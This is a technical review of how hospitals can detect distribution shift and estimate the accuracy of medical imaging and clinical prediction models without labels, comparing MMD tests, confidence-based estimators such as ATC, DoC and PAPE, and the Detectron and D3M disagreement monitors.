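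Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Kore and colleagues used, compares the whole lists at once. A function $k$ scores the similarity of two cases, from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are very different. With $u$ and $u'$ for old cases, $v$ and $v'$ for new ones, and bars for averages over pairs,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(u,u')} + \overline{k(v,v')} - 2\,\overline{k(u,v)}$$

If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

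The third step sets the alarm threshold by resampling. The analyst pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets by chance. The detector raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the resampled ones. This keeps the false-alarm rate of a single check near 5% even with few cases, provided that the cases are exchangeable when nothing has changed, but it doesn't increase the test's power to detect a real change.

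### Why few images and many dimensions weaken the test

When the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares $n$ old cases with $n$ new ones on each of $K$ numbers per case, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% means raising an alarm only if the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of some number exceeds roughly $\sqrt{\ln(40K)/n}$.

| Images in each sample | 1 number per image | 14 numbers | 512 numbers |
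|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 points | 36 points | 45 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |

With 50 images and 14 outputs, the alarm would not go off even if the share of cases scoring above some value rose from 30% among old cases to 60% among new ones. With 4,000 images, it would detect a rise from 30% to 35%.

MMD avoids the Bonferroni correction but can lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, considered two bell-shaped distributions whose means differ by a fixed amount. With the usual setting of the similarity function, MMD² shrinks in proportion to $1/(d+2)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Going from 14 dimensions to 512 makes it about 32 times smaller. Its chance variation shrinks by a factor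 of only about six, so the test needs roughly six times as many images to keep the same power. This assumes that the extra dimensions carry no information about the change. Extra image features often do carry some, so including them can still be worthwhile.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured detection rates directly. They altered two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The best method overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to a classifier's output probabilities. It detected these shares of the changes:

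| New images | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Unless the change is drastic, twenty unlabelled images are therefore not much better than twenty labelled ones for detecting it, but a hospital has far more unlabelled images.

### X-rays before and during COVID-19

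To follow the pandemic, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the two. When too few patients came in, they lengthened the period. The combined detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's AUROC barely changed.

The change could still have made the model worse at detecting one of the 14 findings, because the AUROC was an average over all of them. When the researchers raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged performance scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. The AUROC also depended on labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can become unreliable when the patient population changes.

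The researchers then created artificial shifts by adding patients of one type to a sample of 4,000 images and comparing it with 4,000 ordinary ones. The combined detector detected the shift when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 or inpatients, it took an extra 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they worry that detectors may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

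Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector detected a 40% relative increase in the share of men, which would take it from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the share rose by 50%. COVID-19 was detectable with 500 images, presumably because it changed the X-rays much more than a different mix of men and women does.

Trillium took about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so it could run the larger test monthly. A hospital that takes ten a day would need 13 months to collect enough for it. Kore and colleagues acknowledge that smaller institutions may have to choose between more frequent checks and more sensitive ones, and they mention heart MRI as an application with few cases a day. They say the people involved should decide, considering how much the model affects patient care. More frequent checks also produce more false alarms,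 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### Features, outputs or both

In the Trillium experiments, the output detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. Other work suggests that this depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared feature tests with output tests on a Spanish collection of chest X-rays in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. With 1,000 new images, feature tests always detected a change of scanner or a change in the share of women, but they detected a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% only 65% of the time. Output tests were better at detecting the rise in pneumonia and worse at detecting the other two shifts. Across the three shifts, the average detection rate was 60% for output tests, 88% for feature tests, and close to 100% when the researchers ran both and corrected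 for multiple testing.

Running both also helps identify the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues use the outputs to estimate how common the disease has become, resample the old cases to match, and repeat the comparison. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence alone. Across chest, breast and eye images, this method correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time with 500 test images. The cause matters because a hospital can often fix a prevalence shift by recalibrating the outputs, but recalibrating after a scanner change may make the model worse.

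### Alarms about harmless changes

A sensitive test will also detect changes that have no effect on the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their detector picked up the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned slightly differently in the two sets.

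*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which harm is impossible. The last layer of a typical image classifier computes its raw outputs as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is a list of features (1,024 in the paper's models) and $W$ and $b$ are fixed. Adding a change $\delta$ to $h$ leaves the outputs exactly the same if $W\delta = 0$. The researchers made six such changes in two chest X-ray models. A feature test on 200 old and 200 new cases raised an alarm for all six, while an output test raised no alarms.

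They also altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and brightness. The feature test detected 97% of these changes and the output test 52%. The feature test's results did not help predict how much the models' Brier scores would worsen, but shifts in the average predicted probability did. The feature test was better than these shifts at predicting losses of AUROC, so neither kind of test is a general measure of harm. The alterations were artificial and the two models were mediocre (AUROC of 0.73 and 0.71 on these X-rays), although two better models gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

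Badea and colleagues recommend that when a feature alarm is the only sign of a problem, staff check the scanner settings and image processing rather than withdraw the model. This seems sensible, since the same kind of input shift can improve an income-prediction model's performance in one region and worsen it in another. Detectors based on disagreement between models are designed to raise alarms only for harmful shifts.

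### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) combined shift detection with retraining. The model used hospital records, not images, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The data covered 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. After testing several detectors on artificial shifts, the researchers chose to apply MMD to the model's outputs.

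The detector found shifts between age groups, for patients from nursing homes, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. Some of these shifts reduced the model's performance. For example, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after the change in blood test orders. The detector found no shift after two other hospitals upgraded a third blood test. It also found none over the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

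The researchers tried two remedies. The first was transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned at other hospitals. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 on average, at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained first on community hospitals alone. These gains had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are imprecise. Similarity between hospitals seems to matter as well as the amount of data, because adding more community data made the model worse at academic hospitals.

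The second remedy was continual learning, in which the detector's alarms trigger an update of the model. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The paper reports that during the pandemic it raised AUROC by 0.44 over a never-updated model, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the old model would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing. Yet the paper reports 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in the main diagnostic groups. A gain of 0.044 would fit the other results better.

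A small hospital would struggle to copy the second remedy. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time, and the seven hospitals each contributed an average of only about 1,900 patients a year. The alarm needs no labels, but each update used recorded deaths from the previous 60 days. A hospital with those records could also measure the model's performance directly, with a delay of a few weeks.

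### What inputs cannot reveal, and why to watch them anyway

None of these detectors can reveal pure concept shift, since it leaves the inputs unchanged. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths, which would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. Those patients' X-rays might look no different from X-rays taken before vaccination.

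The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the inputs have not changed, and it is even weaker at a small site. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* adds that changes in the mix of patient subgroups are particularly hard to detect, and that hospitals often do not record the characteristics that define those subgroups.

Inputs are worth monitoring mainly because they are available immediately and cost almost nothing to collect, whereas a diagnosis may take months and a radiologist's labels are expensive. Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide when to pay for labels, much like the two-stage scheme of Dolin and colleagues.

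Input monitoring can also correct a labelled check that has gone out of date. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks its model on 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. The monthly check will show an error rate of about 11%. If the patients become 90% women and the hospital keeps its old sample, the check will still show about 11%, while the true rate will have risen to 19%. The hospital can detect this change in its patients without outcome data.

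After an alarm, a site can check whether the shift is harmful by labeling only some of the new cases. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model is wrong about many of these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the new images. However, the second classifier was poor at detecting shifts with 100 images or fewer, so a small site may have to pick out the unusual X-rays by eye.

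## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

An alarm about changed X-rays does not show how many more mistakes the model now makes. But most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, and a hospital can use these probabilities to estimate accuracy, sensitivity and other scores without labels. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, using three public collections of chest X-rays (CheXpertPlus, PadChest and NIH) with between 112,120 and 223,228 images each. On each collection they trained one model to detect fluid around the lungs, one to detect an enlarged heart and one to detect a collapsed lung. They then estimated each model's performance on new images from its own collection and on images from the other two, and compared the estimates with the true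 scores.

### Adding up probabilities

The simplest estimator takes the model's probabilities at face value, which is justified if the model is calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives ten patients these probabilities and flags everyone at 0.5 or above:

- Flagged: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6
- Not flagged: 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

The probabilities of the four flagged patients add up to 3, so the hospital should expect three true positives and one false positive. The probabilities of the other six add up to 1, so it should expect one missed case and five true negatives. The expected accuracy is (3 + 5)/10, or 80%. This equals the average confidence. Confidence is the probability that a prediction is right, so it is 0.9 both for a flagged patient with a probability of 0.9 and for an unflagged patient with a probability of 0.1. The expected precision, the share of flagged patients who have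 the disease, is 3/4.

Sensitivity is roughly 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The exact figure for these ten patients is 78%, because the expected value of a ratio differs from the ratio of the expected values. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) extended the method from accuracy to these other scores in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*. They found that the average gap between the approximate and exact values is below 0.1 percentage points by 100 cases, and they recommend the exact calculation for small batches.

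Two other estimators allow for over- or underconfidence by using labelled validation data from the development site. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of cases above that cut-off at the new site is the estimated accuracy there. For example, if the model was right on 90% of validation cases and its confidence exceeded 0.65 on 90% of them, the cut-off is 0.65. If 82% of cases at the new site exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Difference of confidences (DoC), in its simplest form, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy. If average confidence is 93% on the validation data and 87% at the new site, the estimate drops from 90% to 84%.

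ATC and DoC originally estimated only accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues extended them by handling flagged and unflagged images separately. They match the cut-off for flagged images to the validation precision, and the cut-off for unflagged images to the share of negative predictions that were right in validation. Multiplying each group's estimate by its number of images at the new site estimates the true positives and true negatives, and the remaining images in each group are the false positives and false negatives. These four counts make up the confusion matrix, which gives sensitivity, specificity and precision.

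### Errors on other collections

On images from a model's own collection, ATC, DoC and their extensions were accurate to within 4 percentage points on average for every score. The average errors on the other two collections were larger:

| Estimator | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
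| ATC, extended | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| DoC | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| DoC, extended | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Precision estimates based on average confidence were off by 47 points even on a model's own collection, probably because the models were poorly calibrated. Flühmann and colleagues conclude that their extended methods reliably predict clinically relevant scores. That seems fair for accuracy but generous for sensitivity, where the best method's average error is as large as a fall from 90% to 80%.

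Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on a small number of missed cases. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and half of those have the disease. If 99% of the negative predictions are right, the model misses 9 cases and its sensitivity is 85%. If 97% are right, it misses 27 and its sensitivity falls to 65%, while its accuracy falls only from 94% to 92%.

The researchers also simulated two shifts on CheXpertPlus. In the first, they added white bars to the X-rays, mostly to those showing fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. They then tested it on sets of 1,000 images in which the bars matched the diagnosis less often. Performance fell, and the estimates fell too, but by less. The model was still too confident about images on which the bars misled it.

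In the second, they varied the share of patients with fluid from 5% to 95%, starting from an original 38%. Every estimator did poorly, because probabilities calibrated for one share of sick patients are wrong for another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and a calibrated model flags 80 of them along with 20 healthy patients. It gives each flagged patient a probability of 80% and everyone else 2.2%. If the number of sick patients rises to 300 and they look the same as before, the model flags 240 of them and about 16 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is still 80%. But the unchanged probabilities add up to 204 true positives and 17 missed cases, when the model actually missed 60, so the estimated sensitivity is 93%. The estimated accuracy is within a point of the true one, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice the error in sensitivity.

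Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining these estimates with methods that detect and identify shifts. Better calibration could also help. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. Over 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. However, they mainly considered changes in how images are acquired, and the calibration still uses labelled data from the original site. When Flühmann and colleagues tried class-specific calibration with average confidence, the models became much better calibrated, but the estimates did not consistently improve.

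A hospital choosing between models may need only a ranking, although a ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels from the new hospital. The rank correlation with their true performance reached 0.943, which for six models means that two adjacent models were swapped.

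### The interval at 20 and 200 cases

Even for a perfectly calibrated model, chance affects how many predictions in a batch turn out right. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, treat each prediction as an independent coin toss with its own probability $s_i$ of being right. The number right, $K$, then follows a Poisson binomial distribution:

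$$P(K = k) = \sum_{A \in F_k} \; \prod_{i \in A} s_i \prod_{j \notin A} (1 - s_j)$$

where $F_k$ contains every way of choosing $k$ of the $n$ predictions. The mean is $\sum s_i$ and the variance is $\sum s_i(1-s_i)$. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. With the same mix of confidences as in the ten-patient example, it looks like this:

| Cases | Expected number right | 95% interval | Accuracy |
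|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 12 to 19 | 60% to 95% |
| 200 | 160 | 149 to 170 | 74.5% to 85% |

Kivimäki and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data that were calibrated by construction. At each batch size from 100 to 500, the interval contained the batch's true accuracy in about 95% of 10,000 trials.

The interval describes the accuracy of one batch, which depends partly on chance. A site usually cares more about the model's long-run accuracy on such patients, which average confidence estimates much more precisely. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the confidences and 0.4 for a record of right and wrong predictions. The variance of the confidences is therefore 16 times smaller, so 20 unlabelled cases give as precise an estimate of long-run accuracy as 320 labelled ones, to within about 4 percentage points.

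This would almost solve the small site's problem if the model's probabilities were right, but all of the extra precision comes from assuming that they are. If the model is overconfident by 10 points at the new site, the estimate will be 10 points too high, however many cases the site collects.

### When calibration does not carry over

Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) tested average confidence on eight real datasets, each with a shifted portion, in batches of 500 cases. The last column gives the average error of the estimate after the shift:

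| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (tutoring) | 94.2% | 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Food stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
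| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

(The paper calls these mean absolute errors, but the smallest must be averages in which over- and underestimates cancel out, since chance alone moves the accuracy of 500 cases by about a point.)

The researchers describe most of the errors as relatively small, but they are less reassuring when compared with the drops in accuracy. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would have produced an error equal to the drop. In five of the eight datasets, the estimate was only slightly better than that assumption or removed less than a third of its error. On the tutoring data, the estimate was about 90% when the model was right only 59% of the time. Across the datasets, the error in estimated accuracy was strongly correlated with the calibration error (0.96).

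Calibration can fail even when only the distribution of inputs changes. In one of the 2024 paper's simulations, a logistic regression model's calibration error rose from 0.1% before the shift to 27% after it. The model's accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but the estimate from average confidence barely dropped. Two more flexible models remained well calibrated in the same simulation, and their accuracy estimates were off by about one percentage point.

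A probability can be right on average but wrong for each type of patient. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 70% probability of disease, and 45 of the 50 young patients and 25 of the 50 elderly patients have it. The model is calibrated, because 70 of the 100 have the disease. At a clinic where 80% of such patients are elderly, only 58% will have the disease, even though the risk within each age group is the same.

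### Reweighting the reference data

Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) corrects for this kind of failure. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, most of whom work at the monitoring software company NannyML, developed it for models that use tabular data and make yes-or-no predictions (*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, 2024). The method has three steps.

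First, the analyst estimates how much more common each kind of case is at the new site than in the labelled reference data. This density ratio, $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, comes from a second classifier trained to tell new cases from reference cases. If $h(x)$ is the probability it gives that a case is new, and there are $n_s$ reference cases and $n_t$ new ones, then

$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}$$

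In the clinic example, the share of elderly patients rises from 50% to 80%, so each elderly reference patient gets a weight of 1.6 and each young one a weight of 0.4.

Second, the analyst recalibrates the model's probabilities on the weighted reference data. The patients with a 70% probability now count as $0.4 \times 45 + 1.6 \times 25 = 58$ sick out of 100, so their recalibrated probability is 58%, which is correct for the clinic. Third, the analyst adds up the recalibrated probabilities at the new site, as in the ten-patient example. The model's predictions stay the same. Białek and colleagues prove that, for scores that are averages over cases, such as accuracy, the error of the estimate is at most the calibration error that remains at the new site.

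PAPE was tested on US census data from all 50 states, with five prediction tasks (such as income and employment) and five types of model. The models were trained on 2015 data, the 2016 data served as the labelled reference, and performance was estimated for 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After exclusions, the test covered 959 combinations of dataset and model, and 36,557 batches. The errors below are in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation of the score in a batch of 2,000. F1 combines precision and sensitivity.

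| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Average confidence, calibrated on reference data | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Importance weighting uses the same density ratios but applies them directly to the right and wrong predictions in the reference data. PAPE was best on every measure, and its errors were close to the 0.8 standard errors that chance alone would produce, but its lead over ordinary average confidence was modest. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 points, so the average error was about 1.4 points when assuming accuracy hadn't changed, 1.0 with average confidence, and 0.9 with PAPE.

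PAPE also did best on the eight datasets in the previous table, where the shifts may have involved more than the inputs. Its average error in estimating accuracy was 1.52 standard errors, compared with 2.11 for assuming no change. But the researchers fitted the estimators partly on labelled data from the shifted portions, which a new site would not have.

### What a small site would have to know

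PAPE relies on $P(Y \mid X)$ being the same at the new site, so, like the detectors that compare inputs, it cannot detect concept shift. Kivimäki and colleagues advise using confidence-based estimators only where one can expect no concept shift. A small hospital has little reason to expect this if its treatments or its way of recording diagnoses differ from those at the hospital that supplied the reference data.

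A site could test the model's probabilities against some labels of its own, but 20 labels are too few. Suppose the model's average confidence is 80% and its true accuracy is 60%. If the model were calibrated, the site should expect it to get between 12 and 19 of 20 cases right, as in the earlier table. With a true accuracy of 60%, it will get fewer than 12 right only 40% of the time, so the site will usually miss the 20-point error. With 200 labels the site would almost certainly notice the error, but it could then measure accuracy directly. A few labels may be more useful for correcting a label-free estimate than for testing it.

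The reference data must also contain patients like those at the new site, since weighting cannot make up for a missing group such as children. Weighting also works poorly when the two populations overlap only slightly. If a type of patient makes up 5% of the reference data and 99% of the new site's patients, 6,000 labelled reference cases provide only about as much information as 300 unweighted cases.

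Finally, the site needs enough unlabelled cases to estimate the density ratios. Białek and colleagues leave the exact number to future research. Their main tests used 2,000 new cases at a time and at least 6,000 labelled reference cases. When they varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 on one employment task in California, all the methods were less accurate on smaller batches.

The clinic example gives a rough lower limit on the number of cases needed, because only age group differs there. If 16 of the clinic's first 20 patients with a 70% probability are elderly, the 95% interval for the elderly share is 56% to 94%, and the recalibrated probability could be anywhere from 52% to 67%. If 160 of the first 200 are elderly, the recalibrated probability is between 56% and 60%. So a couple of hundred cases may be enough for one known yes-or-no feature. A real model uses many features, and Białek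 and colleagues warn that more features require more data. If each estimate used 2,000 cases, as theirs did, a hospital with 1,000 relevant encounters a year would get one estimate every two years.

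## Detecting harm from 10, 20 or 50 unlabelled cases

Input tests on a few dozen cases detect only drastic changes, and confidence-based estimates go wrong when the model is overconfident. Another way to monitor without labels is to check whether alternative models disagree with the deployed one. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced one such monitor, Detectron, and tested it on as few as ten cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) later introduced another, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which a site can run without the training data. Both are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms the model's performance.

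### Why models disagree where the deployed model fails

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They make similar predictions for patients like those in the training data, because a model that predicted differently would make errors on that data. Their predictions can differ for other patients, whom the training data doesn't cover. Suppose all the training patients are under 60. In one model, the predicted risk of heart disease keeps rising with age, and in another it levels off at 55. The two models will agree about most patients under 60 but disagree about many 80-year-olds.

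Two models that give different answers for a patient cannot both be right, so their error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 40% of new patients, their average error rate is at least 20%. However, the alternative model could be making all the errors.

Detectron looks for such disagreement by training a rival model to classify the training cases correctly but contradict the deployed model on the new cases. With $m$ new cases, each contradiction counts $1/(m+1)$ as much as a correct training case, so all the contradictions together count for less than one training case. The rival should therefore contradict the deployed model only where it can do so without getting training cases wrong. The analyst trains up to five rivals, each to contradict the deployed model on the new cases where the earlier rivals agreed with it, and records the share of new cases on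 which at least one rival disagreed with it. Repeating the procedure on 100 batches of familiar cases gives the alarm threshold.

This should make the monitor ignore some harmless shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and it was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85. Rivals trained on the same digits should learn the same tolerance, so they should rarely disagree with it about a digit at 30 degrees. Their training has to stop early, though, because a flexible network eventually learns to give a different answer from the deployed model on every case, including familiar ones.

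### D3M's three steps

D3M replaces the search for rivals with random sampling. The developer first trains the model with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each class a bell-shaped distribution of scores instead of a single score, to show how uncertain the score is. The deployed prediction $\bar{y}_i$ for case $i$ is the most probable class after averaging over these distributions.

Second, the developer records how much disagreement is normal. For a batch of $m$ held-out cases, the software draws 5,000 sets of scores and uses the resulting probabilities to pick a class at random for each case. The statistic is the highest disagreement rate among the 5,000 sets:

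$$\phi = \max_{k} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the class picked for case $i$ in set $k$. The developer repeats this for 1,000 resampled batches.

Third, the site calculates $\phi$ for $m$ new cases and raises an alarm if $\phi$ reaches a chosen quantile of the 1,000 recorded values. For a 10% false-alarm rate, that quantile is the 90th percentile.

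D3M's sampling takes much less computation than training rival models, but it changes what the monitor measures. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the software samples each case separately, so the 5,000 sets of answers do not come from 5,000 coherent models. At the setting they used for everything except the pathology slides, the chance that a sampled class differs from the prediction is one minus the model's confidence. D3M is then in effect a test of whether confidence has fallen, and it could miss a model that is overconfident at a new hospital.

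The statistic is also coarse in small batches. If the model is 80% confident about each of ten familiar cases, the maximum is seven disagreements in about two-thirds of batches. Raising the alarm threshold from eight disagreements to nine would cut the false-alarm rate from 32% to 2%, and no threshold would give a rate in between. Real batches mix cases with different confidences, which makes these jumps somewhat smaller.

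### Heart disease, pathology slides and photographs

Both papers used the same three datasets. In the heart-disease data, the model predicts whether a patient has the disease from nine features, such as age and blood pressure. The training patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the test patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The second dataset contains slides of lymph-node tissue that may contain cancer, with three hospitals for training and another for testing. The third contains everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), with a newer test set designed to resemble the original. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on the slides and from 87% to 77% on the photographs. On heart disease, a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

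The table gives the share of trials in which each monitor detected the shift. The figures after ± are standard deviations across ten runs.

| Data and number of cases | D3M | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 38% ± 19 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease, 20 | 25% ± 28 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| Heart disease, 50 | 69% ± 33 | 82% | 100% | 98% |
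| Slides, 10 | 89% ± 20 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Slides, 20 | 93% ± 5 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Slides, 50 | 99% ± 2 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Photographs, 10 | 40% ± 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Photographs, 20 | 45% ± 10 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| Photographs, 50 | 74% ± 12 | 83% | 92% | 74% |

The best simpler method on the heart disease data was a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. On the photographs, it was an ensemble of independently trained networks. On the slides, it was MMD with a learned similarity function with 10 or 20 cases, and a test of distance from the training data with 50.

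The comparison favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues ran it at a 10% false-alarm rate, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those in the Detectron paper, which used 5%. Their table also omits the entropy version of Detectron, which was best or joint best in eight of the nine settings. This version averages the predictions of the deployed model and its rivals and measures how uncertain the result is, instead of counting contradictions.

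D3M's results are probably optimistic for another reason. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the settings that combined few false alarms with the highest detection rate. Measuring the detection rate requires examples of the harmful shift. They then counted only runs whose measured false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%. A developer could check the false-alarm rate before deployment, but could not tune the monitor on a shift that has not happened yet.

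On heart disease, D3M's detection rate was 13 percentage points lower with 20 cases than with 10, although more evidence should help. With ten runs and such large spreads, that difference could easily be chance. The spread is a bigger problem for a hospital, which would have only one trained and calibrated monitor, and that monitor might rarely detect anything. D3M did much better with larger batches, detecting the heart-disease shift in 93% of trials (± 10) with 100 cases and 99% (± 1) with 200.

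### Why slides are easy and patient records hard

The new hospital prepared and scanned its slides differently, so nearly all of them have visibly higher contrast, and ten are enough to detect the change. In the heart-disease data, the two groups of hospitals differ mainly in their mix of patients. Each of the nine features has a similar distribution in both groups, and a 60-year-old with high blood pressure could have come from either. A monitor therefore needs many patients to detect the difference.

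How easily a monitor detects a shift depends on how much information each case provides, which can have little to do with how much harm the shift does. The heart-disease model went from useful to worse than guessing, yet its shift was much harder to detect than the shift in the slides. The model's AUROC of 0.42 may also be a sign of concept shift, which disagreement monitors are not designed to detect.

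### Harmless drift and a harmful age shift

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 internal-medicine patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient. The model predicted death within 14 days. These tests used batches of 200 patients and a 5% false-alarm rate.

In the first test, the researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so any alarm was false. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods tested. In the second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced a growing share of the test patients with people over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% among those they replaced. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best of the other methods.

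The first test is better evidence for D3M, because D3M differs from an ordinary test of the inputs by ignoring harmless drift. The age shift is so extreme that a hospital could detect it from its patients' birth dates.

### What the guarantees require

The theory covers an idealized D3M for yes-or-no predictions, which searches through every model of the same type that is about as accurate as the deployed one on the old data. If there are enough training data, its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. For detection, it is enough to have a number of new cases on the order of

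$$m \sim \frac{d_p + \ln(1/\beta)}{(\xi - 2\epsilon_f)^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the largest rise in disagreement that any of these models shows on the new data, $\epsilon_f$ is the deployed model's original error rate, $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing the shift, and $d_p$ measures how flexible the set of accurate models is. If disagreement rises by 30 percentage points, a model with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many cases as one with a 5% error rate.

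The monitor can fail completely when the deployed model is poor. If the model is wrong on 20% of familiar cases, other equally accurate models may already disagree with it on up to 40% of them. When the maximum disagreement is no higher on new cases than on familiar ones, the chance of an alarm is at best roughly the false-alarm rate, however many cases the site collects.

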